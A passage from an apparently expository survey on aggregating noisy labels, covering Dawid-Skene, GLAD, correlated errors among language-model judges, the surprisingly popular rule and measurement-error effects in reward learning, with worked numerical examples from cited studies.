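Treating the majority verdict as the truth makes the radiologists look more accurate than they are. If two of them miss a case, the majority verdict is "healthy", so both misses count as correct and the third radiologist's detection of the thickening counts as a false alarm. EM gradually corrects this. Starting from the majority verdicts, one round gives a man flagged only by radiologist 1 about a 10% chance of being affected and raises the expected number of affected men from 76 to about 80. At the maximum-likelihood estimates, that man's chance is 27% and the expected number is just over 90. However, with so few affected men, the estimated miss rates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

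### Why three labelers are usually enough

It may seem surprising that agreement alone can reveal accuracy. The reason is easiest to see with two possible labels and labelers who are equally accurate on both. If A is right with probability a and B with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate s satisfies

2s − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Of the three labelers above, A and B would agree 58% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 52%. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so we recover A's accuracy, a = 0.9, without using any true labels.

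The agreement rate between two labelers gives only one equation for two unknown accuracies. A 58% agreement rate fits accuracies of 90% and 60%, but it also fits two labelers who are each right 70% of the time.

Walter and Irwig count the unknowns and the independent proportions in the data for the general case, in which each labeler has two error rates. With R labelers, there are 2R + 1 unknowns, including the share of positive items, and 2^R − 1 proportions. Two labelers give five unknowns and three proportions, and three labelers give seven of each. Equal numbers do not prove that the solution is unique, but *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) derives conditions for uniqueness from Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables. With three labelers, a good fit is not evidence that the errors are independent,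 because there are no extra proportions to test the model against. Four labelers give six extra proportions, which allow such a test.

The guarantee fails if B guesses at random, because 2b − 1 is then zero and the calculation above divides by it. The calculation also requires many more items when labelers are close to guessing. Two labelers with 52% accuracy agree 50.08% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% would take more than a million items.

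A project with only two labelers needs other information to estimate their errors. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine two language-model classifiers, starting EM from 400 gold labels and using priors that favored accurate classifiers. Any conclusion about which classifier to trust therefore depends largely on the gold labels and priors.

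### Naming the classes

The equation (2a − 1)² = 0.64 has a second solution, a = 0.1, which gives B and C accuracies of 40%. This solution swaps the names of the two classes and fits the data equally well, so collecting more labels cannot rule it out. With K possible labels, there are K! ways to name the classes, all with the same likelihood.

To choose among the possible ways of naming the classes, researchers assume that labelers are mostly right. Starting EM from the vote shares builds in this assumption. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid-Skene to panels of language-model judges, picks the naming that agrees better with the majority votes.

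The assumption fails if, for example, most labelers have misread the instructions. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, but B and C only 30%. These labelers agree exactly as often as labelers with accuracies of 10%, 70% and 70%, so the usual convention leads to the second solution. That solution reverses the inferred labels and treats each of A's labels as strong evidence for the opposite label.

Something similar can happen even when labelers don't misunderstand the whole task. Suppose that of 100 answers, 50 are correct, 20 are wrong but confidently worded, and 30 are wrong and hesitantly worded. Four reviewers are fooled by the confident wording, and a fifth is an expert who makes no mistakes.

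| Answers | Four reviewers | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 50 correct | Accept | Accept |
| 20 wrong but confident | Accept | Reject |
| 30 wrong and hesitant | Reject | Reject |

EM starts by giving the confident wrong answers a 0.8 probability of being correct. After one round this is above 0.999, because the four reviewers agree on everything and only the expert disagrees with them. EM finally estimates that 70 answers are correct, that the four reviewers never err, and that the expert wrongly rejects 29% of correct answers. These estimates reproduce the frequency of every pattern of votes exactly, so neither restarting the algorithm nor collecting more answers of the same kinds would change them.

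The example breaks the independence assumption, since the same answers fool all four reviewers. When errors are independent, the model can work even if reviewers are wrong about most items in a class, as long as they accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose each of 101 reviewers accepted 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, with independent errors. A majority vote would accept most wrong answers, but the model could easily separate the two groups, because correct answers would get about 91 acceptances and wrong ones about 71.

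### Letting items differ in difficulty

Dawid-Skene gives a labeler the same error rates on every item of a class. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added item difficulty in a model called GLAD:

P(labeler is right about an item) = σ(ability × easiness)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Easiness is always positive, and as it approaches zero, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. Ability can be negative, which means the labeler can tell the classes apart but reverses them, out of malice or because of "a consistent misunderstanding". GLAD estimates abilities, easiness and true labels together with EM, and a prior centered on a positive ability determines which class gets which name.

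To see whether difficulty matters, Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labelers and 1,000 images. Everyone labeled the easy half correctly. On the hard half, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the images wrong, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but it must have been 1 to 25, because with 48 labelers who were 95% accurate, the majority would almost never be wrong.

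The easy images explain the gap between the two models. Over all images, the good labelers are right 97.5% of the time and the bad ones 77%, so in Dawid-Skene a good labeler's vote should weigh about three times as much as a bad one's. Labelers disagree only on the hard images, where a good labeler's vote should weigh 18 times as much.

In a test on real data, 20 crowdworkers judged whether the smiles in 160 photos were genuine or social. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photos, compared with 72% for majority voting. Always answering "social" would have matched the experts on 64%.

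GLAD describes each labeler with one ability instead of a full error matrix, so it cannot represent reviewers who recognize correct answers better than wrong ones. With more than two labels, it also treats all wrong labels as equally likely, which *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) calls unrealistic. Difficulty can lower a competent labeler's accuracy only to 50%, so if nearly everyone accepts a confident wrong answer, the best fit is an easy item whose true label is "correct".

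### Training a classifier at the same time

Dawid-Skene does not use the items' features. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) replaces the fixed share π with a classifier's prediction for each item. Each round of EM trains the classifier on the current probabilities, then uses its predictions as the starting odds that the votes update. If the classifier gave the disputed answer from the earlier example a 10% chance of being correct, the starting odds would be 1 to 9, and the votes of A, B and C would raise them to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

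They tested this on 2,115 regions of mammograms with biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists, three of them not much better than chance. They measured the classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malignant region above a random benign one. The AUC was 0.882 when they trained on majority votes, 0.913 with their method, and 0.915 when they trained on the biopsy results. In a further comparison, estimating the labels and training the classifier jointly gave an AUC of 0.905, while estimating the labels first and then training the classifier gave 0.884.

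The simulated radiologists erred independently, as the model assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the method scored 0.879, compared with 0.828 for majority voting and 0.909 for biopsy labels. It still closed more than half of the gap between majority voting and biopsy labels, although 75 lesions is a small sample. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that real radiologists' labels are not independent, because nearly all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer.

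Joint training can reinforce a mistake that most labelers share. If labelers favor confident wording and the classifier can detect it, the classifier will learn to give confident wrong answers a high prior probability of being correct. An expert's label rejecting such an answer then has to outweigh that prior as well as the other reviewers' labels.

### Labelers with few labels

Estimating error rates by counting mistakes works badly for labelers who have judged only a few items. A labeler who has judged three correct answers and accepted them all gets an estimated error rate of zero on correct answers, so the model treats their next rejection as proof that an answer is wrong.

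Raykar and colleagues prevent this with a beta prior, which acts like a set of imaginary earlier judgments. Suppose the prior is worth ten judgments of correct answers, seven of them right. If the labeler then gets three real ones right, the estimate is 10/13, or 77%, instead of 100%. After 300 right and none wrong, the estimate is 99%, and the prior hardly matters. A hierarchical model also estimates the prior from the whole pool of labelers, so it initially treats a newcomer as a typical member. If most of the pool shares a misconception, the newcomer's estimated error rates will be too low as well.

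*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems understand emotion, uses beta priors for annotators who compare pairs of items. It estimates a separate reliability for each annotator and type of emotional judgment, so each estimate rests on little data. The paper cautions that these reliabilities are estimates that depend on the model, not independent measurements of accuracy.

### Preference data

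In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to comparisons between chatbot responses, with "tie" as a third label. One of their datasets was MultiPref, which has 227 annotators. They scored each annotator by averaging the three diagonal entries of the annotator's error matrix. The mean score was 0.65, compared with 0.33 for random answers. Most of the annotators with very low scores had labeled few comparisons, and the method has no prior to stabilize their estimates, so their scores are weak evidence of their competence.

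The model inferred a tie in 29% of the comparisons, whereas simply combining the votes produced ties in 12%. Huang and colleagues removed the ties and trained language models on the remaining pairs with DPO. They also gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. The table shows how often a small model, Llama-3-8B, beat an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

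| Treatment of the comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Votes combined equally | 43.7% |
| Votes combined equally, least confident comparisons removed | 45.2% |
| Weighting by agreement only | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 45.4% |
| Dawid-Skene labels and weighting | 46.6% |

Dawid-Skene labels alone did hardly better here than dropping the comparisons the annotators had felt unsure about. The difference was larger on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the length-adjusted win rates were 37.5% and 36.1%. With a stronger starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, the full method lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%.

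The second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the judgments listed first for each comparison as one annotator's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. The Arena-Hard win rate of Llama-3-8B still rose from 35.0% to 36.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the positions capture real differences in how people annotate. But the improvement without real identities also suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing ambiguous pairs rather than from knowing which annotators to trust.

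Dawid-Skene also assumes that each item has one true label, which may not exist when annotators' values differ. Huang and colleagues describe their "true preference" as a statistical summary, not an objective answer. Even so, an annotator with unusual but consistent tastes gets a low reliability score, just as a careless annotator would, and has less influence on the trained model.

### Repeated judgments by one language model

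Language models make it cheap to collect many labels for each item. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that changing the wording or the model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend repeating each judgment with several prompts and models. A cheaper practice is to ask one model the same question several times.

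A simple version of Dawid-Skene seems to fit this case. All the judgments come from one model, so they share one error matrix, and only the number of acceptances per item matters. If repeated judgments are independent given the true label, three per item are enough to identify the error rates, up to the naming of the classes.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. On the 150 answers from a balanced dataset, ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that is wrong about an answer once tends to be wrong about it again.

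The simple model wrongly treats this consistency as evidence of accuracy. If a judge accepts an answer ten times out of ten, a low error rate explains that better than ten independent mistakes. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the simple model underestimated the sum of the two error rates, by a median of 0.31. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value calculated from human labels.

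Zhang and Martinez propose giving each item its own acceptance probability, drawn from a beta distribution around the average for its true class. This adds one parameter, the correlation between repeated judgments, and raises the minimum number of judgments per item from three to five. On the balanced dataset, the new intervals contained the human-label value 90% of the time, but they were about twelve times as wide as the old ones. The new model only partly solves the problem, because in simulations with a correlation of 0.9 it still estimated a total error rate of about 0.06 when the true rate was 0.25.

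How well either model can work depends on the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. When the gap was above 0.8, the estimated probabilities ranked answers with an average AUC of 0.96. Under the standard prompt, the smallest judge accepted 88% of correct answers and 79% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.09. In theory, that gap is enough to identify which estimated group contains the correct answers, but the AUC was only 0.56.

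In seven settings, all on the harder dataset and without a reference answer to check against, the gap was zero or negative. The naming convention was then wrong, and the average AUC was 0.37, worse than guessing. Gold labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 27 to 4 percentage points, although Zhang and Martinez chose those items in a way that makes the result look better. The AUC for the remaining items rose only to 0.41.

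## When most labelers share the same mistake

Suppose nine reviewers from the running example all accept an answer. If their errors are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 2.25, as before. Together, the nine acceptances multiply the odds by almost 1,500, so an answer that started at even odds is 99.9% likely to be correct. But if all nine reviewers react to the wording in the same way, the last eight acceptances add no information to the first. The odds are then 2.25 to 1, so the answer is 69% likely to be correct.

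Language models used as judges often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guessers would do as well with four options per question.

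Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models with the same developer or base architecture.

### Counting effective votes

To measure the overlap, give each labeler an error score of 1 on every item they get wrong and 0 on every item they get right. Let φ be the correlation between two labelers' error scores, averaged over all pairs of labelers. If each labeler's scores have variance v, the average of k labelers' scores has variance

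(v / k) · (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With independent errors, φ is zero and the variance is v/k. So k correlated labelers have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones, which is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Survey statisticians use this formula, due to Leslie Kish, for samples of people who resemble each other. When φ = 1, any number of labelers counts as one vote. For any positive φ, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/φ, so with φ = 0.4 a thousand labelers count as fewer than 2.5 votes.

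Calculating φ requires gold labels to identify which verdicts were errors. A positive φ can arise just because some items are harder than others, so it doesn't prove that labelers share a misconception. Even if the reviewers in the running example err independently given the true label, φ is 0.12, because they all do worse on wrong answers. Nine of them would then amount to 4.6 effective votes.

### Nine language models as judges

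In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main dataset, MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. SNLI has the same task with different sentences, and in AlphaNLI the task is to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. 100 people had labeled each item, and their majority choice served as the gold label.

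On MNLI, the mean φ was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, an error rate of 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error matrices as the real ones but voted independently. The simulation used separate matrices for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The table compares the simulated and real results. It includes results for RewardBench, a set of comparisons between chatbot responses, from which Kohli also took 1,000 items.

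| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

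Dawid-Skene and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent judges, even though the weighted vote used gold labels to set its weights. One reason is that the judges' accuracies were similar. On MNLI they ranged from 64% to 72%, so weighting votes by accuracy was almost the same as counting them equally. A method that set weights using the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI.

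Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges and that no weighting scheme can solve it. This is somewhat too strong, because always following the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. However, identifying the best judge requires gold labels.

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the judges' output more random also had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes on MNLI to 1.94.

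Differences in difficulty explain some of the correlation, but apparently not most of it. On MNLI, controlling for ten levels of human disagreement explained only 13.5% of the gap. The effective votes also stayed between 1.85 and 2.40 when Kohli looked at items with the same gold label. The correlation therefore does not come from one label being harder than another, unlike in the example with φ = 0.12, where it did.

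For comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random from the pooled labels. These amounted to 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the models had. But the comparison favors people, because the gold label is the majority vote of the same 100 annotators. If most of them make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the gold label, and a model that avoids it gets marked wrong.

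The majority may also be a poor standard for ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were among the third of items that people disagreed on most. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the judges had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Modeling a hidden common cause

Dawid-Skene has one hidden variable per item, the true label, and attributes all agreement to it. An obvious extension is to add hidden variables for whatever else the labelers react to. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, do this for panels of language-model judges. In a simple case with one misleading cue, judge j's score for an answer is

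score_j = a_j · quality + b_j · cue + noise

where a_j and b_j say how strongly the judge responds to each. The cue might be confident wording or length.

CARE has two versions. CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, inverts the scores' covariance matrix and splits the result into two parts. One part has few nonzero entries and represents direct links between particular judges, such as two models that copy each other's scoring patterns. The other part represents the hidden factors, and its eigenvectors show how strongly each judge responds to each factor.

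CARE-Tensor handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once we know an answer's quality and whether it has the cue. Three groups are enough to estimate the average scores of four kinds of answers (good and bad, with and without the cue), for much the same reason that three labelers are enough for Dawid-Skene.

Both versions need judges who differ from one another. If every judge had the same a and the same b, the scores would reveal only the sum a · quality + b · cue, and no amount of data could separate quality from the cue. The proof for CARE-SVD also assumes that the judges' responses to the different factors are orthogonal. In the simple case above, with equally noisy judges, this means the products a_j · b_j sum to zero. So if all judges prefer better answers, some must reward confident wording while others penalize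 it. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from this condition do little harm, but a cue that sways every judge in the same direction is a large departure.

Even when CARE separates the factors, it still needs a rule for identifying which one is quality. By default, it picks the strongest, assuming that quality should affect all judges while misleading cues affect fewer judges or have weaker effects. If most judges' scores depend more on confidence than correctness, this rule picks confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings instead, or picking the factor to which the judges respond most evenly. The second option would also pick a misconception that all judges share.

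They tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 fairly small models. On the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest average error of the five methods they compared. The largest reported improvement was 26.8% over majority voting, on UltraFeedback. The improvement over averaging the scores on that dataset was 9%. The table shows accuracy on the other six datasets.

| | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
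|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority voting on all six datasets, in one case by 21 percentage points. CARE-SVD did worse than majority voting on three. Dawid-Skene did much worse than majority voting on the two PKU datasets, as one might expect if it treated correlated mistakes as evidence that labelers were accurate.

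In another test, the judges evaluated worthless responses, including a lone semicolon and the words "Thought process:". Majority voting accepted the semicolon 44% of the time and "Thought process:" 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never accepted either. But CARE-Tensor accepted four other worthless responses between 37% and 50% of the time.

Kohli argues that CARE cannot overcome the correlation between judges either, but did not test it. The results above suggest that CARE can remove part of a shared bias when some judges are more susceptible to it than others. It is unclear whether stronger models differ enough in susceptibility for this to work.

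### Asking labelers to predict each other's answers

Another approach is to ask labelers for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and the people who knew this also expected most others to get it wrong. The researchers therefore chose the answer that was more common than predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

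They illustrate the rule with a simplified model of the Philadelphia question and a similar one, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). Everyone starts with the same prior probability that the answer is yes, and knows what share of people would vote yes if the answer were yes and what share would if it were no. Each person then gets a private piece of evidence, updates the prior by Bayes' rule and votes for the more likely answer.

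| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that "yes" is true | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting yes if it is true | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if it is false | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

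The 81% is an average over yes and no voters. Someone who votes yes on Philadelphia thinks there is a 2/3 chance that yes is correct, in which case 20/21 of people would vote yes, and a 1/3 chance that it is wrong, in which case 2/3 would. They therefore predict that 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7 of people will vote yes. Someone who votes no puts the chance that yes is correct at only 1/6, so they predict 5/7. Since two thirds of people vote yes, the average prediction is 17/21, or 81%. The actual share is only 67%, so "no" is more popular than predicted.

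The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers. So no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right, however many people answer. Prelec and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

They also prove that the surprisingly popular answer to a question with two options is correct under certain conditions. Respondents must share a prior and know how votes would be distributed whichever option is correct. Their private evidence must be independent given the truth, they must reason by Bayes' rule, and there must be enough of them that chance doesn't matter. They must also not all vote for the correct answer, since there would then be nothing to underestimate.

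The proof first shows that the correct answer gets a larger share of the votes than it would if it were false. It then shows that each respondent's prediction of that share is a weighted average of the actual share and the share the answer would get if it were false. The prediction therefore cannot exceed the actual share, and it falls below it unless the respondent is certain of the truth. With more than two options, several answers can be more common than predicted, so the researchers use a more complicated formula. It requires that the people who vote for an answer consider it more likely than everyone else does.

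The rule can solve the previous section's problem, in which four reviewers accept confident wrong answers and only an expert rejects them. Suppose the four expect 95% of reviewers to accept such an answer, while the expert, who knows that the answer is appealing, expects 80%. The average prediction is 92%, but 80% accept it. Rejection is therefore more common than predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular verdict. Dawid-Skene inferred from the same verdicts that the expert was wrong.

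Labelers who know the rule could try to manipulate it by predicting less support for their preferred answer than they expect. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues recommend an earlier scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum. It rewards accurate predictions and also scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual vote share to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, "no" earns about 0.6 and "yes" about −0.2. Under the model's assumptions, a labeler expects to score highest by being honest.

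### How well the rule works

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions. Students judged statements about state capitals, online workers answered trivia questions, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on trivia. On the questions where respondents also reported their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence.

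The art study shows how a reasonable belief can mislead a majority. Most artworks are cheap, so people hesitate to call an unfamiliar one expensive. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional correctly put the price above $30,000 about 30% of the time, but the majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

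Some of the questions were unusually favorable to the rule. The state capital questions always named the state's largest city, and the researchers chose trivia questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in a pilot. However, most of the predicted votes on the trivia questions were close to an even split, which gave the rule little information to use.

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) turns the idea into a model that can also estimate each person's expertise when there are several questions. The model performed well compared with other statistical models on data from seven studies.

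The rule did not clearly help when people forecast American football games. Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"* corrects their 2018 study of online participants who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about the NFL. The rule picked the winner in 170 of 256 games, not 174 as first reported, and a simple majority vote did about as well.

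Under this rule, a small error in the predictions can override a large majority, even if nobody in the minority knows anything special. In one game, participants expected 20% of people to pick the Cleveland Browns, and 22% did. The rule therefore chose the Browns, although 78% had picked their opponent, and the Browns lost.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested the rule on panels of four language models. They inferred the models' predictions from how often their answers coincided on other questions, instead of asking for them. If GPT-4o usually chooses A when Phi-4 does, a choice of A by Phi-4 counts as a prediction that GPT-4o will choose A too. Across 16 panels, the rule beat majority voting 15 times on UltraFeedback, which contains chatbot comparisons, and 4 times on data from a maternal health program. It lost all 16 times on MMLU, which contains multiple-choice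 exam questions.

They prove that when models err independently and do better than chance, the rule gives the correct answer a smaller expected lead than majority voting does. They suggest that language models have less systematic bias than human crowds, so the rule has less to correct. That is hard to reconcile with the strong correlations Kohli found. A more likely problem is that the predictions are inferred from statistics on other questions, so they contain no information about the question being asked. People who knew about Harrisburg, by contrast, also knew that the question would mislead others. So this experiment is weak evidence of what would happen if the models made their own predictions.

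Ai and colleagues' own variant replaces each inferred prediction with the one that would have followed if the model had answered differently. It beat majority voting in 46 of 48 cases. But on the MMLU questions where at least two of four strong models chose the same wrong option, it raised accuracy only from 17.2% to 18.7%. Weighting the models by accuracies estimated from their agreement raised it to 24.8%.

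### Checking a panel for contradictions

We can sometimes show that a panel is unreliable without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 answers and disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so together they made at least 30 errors, and at least one of them made 15 or more. If the project requires 90% accuracy from each reviewer, at least one falls short, although we can't tell which.

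*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalizes this to any number of labels. The method goes through every possible combination of how many items have each true label and checks whether all the judges could meet the required accuracy. If they couldn't for any of these combinations, it raises an alarm. It doesn't require errors to be independent, and a correct calculation never produces a false alarm as long as the items have true labels.

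However, the paper's example appears to be mistaken. GPT-4 and a group of human graders each judged 25 comparisons between chatbot responses, choosing the first response, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they could not both have been more than 50% accurate on every label. But if the correct answers were 7 wins for the first response, 13 for the second and 5 ties, their verdicts would be consistent with GPT-4 being at least 71% accurate on every label and the human graders at least 57%.

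The alarm should therefore not have gone off, even though both graders failed the requirement when judged against experts' votes. The method detects only disagreements too large to be possible if every grader met the required accuracy. As Corrada-Emmanuel points out, it cannot give a warning when all the graders make the same mistake.

If every reviewer accepts the same confident wrong answers, no method based on votes alone can detect the mistake, because flawless reviewers would produce the same votes on a batch with more correct answers.

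Asking labelers to predict each other's answers doesn't help if none of them suspects the mistake. They all accept the confident wrong answers and expect everyone else to do the same, so no answer is more popular than predicted. The surprisingly popular rule works only if at least a few labelers recognize the mistake. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from something other than the labelers' answers, such as gold labels or knowledge of what the labelers believed and could see.

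## What measurement-error statistics adds

So far, a labeling error has meant a switch from one category to another. Epidemiologists more often deal with quantities, such as blood pressure or fiber intake, and have long studied how error in one variable affects a regression. Their results apply here because training a reward model is a kind of regression that predicts labelers' judgments from features of the responses. Their methods also rely on outside evidence, which a project needs when all its labelers make the same mistake.

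### How noise in a feature shrinks its weight

Suppose for now that labelers judge perfectly and that their rating Y of an answer depends only on its correctness C. The learner cannot observe C, but it has a score W = C + e from an automated fact-checker, where the error e averages zero and is unrelated to everything else. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem.

A regression slope is the covariance of the predictor and the outcome, divided by the variance of the predictor. If the true slope of the ratings on C is b, the learner finds

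fitted slope = Cov(W, Y) / Var(W) = b · Var(C) / [Var(C) + Var(e)]

The noise is unrelated to the ratings, so it leaves the covariance unchanged, but it adds to the measurement's variance. The estimated slope is therefore b times the reliability ratio, the share of the measurement's variance that comes from the true quantity. This shrinkage is called attenuation. If the noise has the same variance as correctness, the estimated slope is half of b, however many answers the learner sees.

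The lost weight moves to other features that correlate with correctness. Let fluency F have a correlation of ρ with C, and suppose the learner measures F exactly. If C and F both have variance 1 and the noise has variance s², regressing Y = C on both features gives

weight on W = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + s²)

weight on F = ρ · (1 − weight on W)

With s² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.43 on the fact-checker's score and 0.29 on fluency, although the labelers don't care about fluency. These weights give the learner its best prediction of the ratings, because fluency carries some information about correctness that the noisy score misses. But the prediction makes a bad reward, because a language model trained on it can raise its reward by writing more fluently without becoming more accurate.

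*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) proves a related result for the Bradley-Terry model. The learner has to infer hidden facts, such as a user's goals, from what the user types, so its features contain errors. The bound on the error in the learned reward has one term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another that depends on the feature errors and does not shrink with more comparisons.

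### Which variable contains the error

The fact-checker's error is classical error, in which the measurement scatters around the truth. Other kinds of error have different effects, and in reward learning they can occur in the features or the labels.

| Error | Example in reward learning | Effect on a linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Classical error in a feature | A noisy fact-checking score for each answer | Its weight shrinks and correlated features gain weight |
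| Berkson error in a feature | Every answer gets the average correctness of answers on its topic | No bias, but less precision |
| Differential error in a feature | Somebody who knows how labelers rated an answer scores its correctness | Bias in any direction |
| Random error in the ratings | Slips | No bias, but less precision |
| Error in the ratings that depends on a feature | Labelers overrate fluent answers | The misconception becomes part of the weights |

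With Berkson error, the true value scatters around the recorded value instead of the other way round. *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* discusses job exposure matrices, which give every worker in an occupation the same estimated exposure to a hazard. If the true value C equals the recorded value W plus an error e that is unrelated to W, then bC = bW + b·e. The slope on W is still b, and b·e only adds scatter. This result is exact only for linear models. In a logistic model such as Bradley-Terry, an error with a standard deviation of 1 would shrink a slope of 1 by roughly 15%.

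Differential error depends on the outcome. In health studies, for example, people who have fallen ill may remember their past diet differently from people who have not. In reward learning, an annotator who knows that labelers liked an answer may score it as more correct. Suppose the ratings Y are unrelated to true correctness C, but the annotator records W = C + 0.5Y, where C and Y have variance 1. Regressing Y on W then gives a slope of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, although the true slope is zero. A project can avoid this by scoring features before anyone sees the labels.

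The labels are the outcome of the regression. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) notes that random errors in an outcome add scatter without biasing the slope, because they average out. That is true of ratings on a scale, but with yes-or-no labels, even random slips flatten the relationship between features and labels, as described in the earlier section on error matrices. Errors also average out only if their mean is zero at every value of the features, which is not the case when labelers share a misconception.

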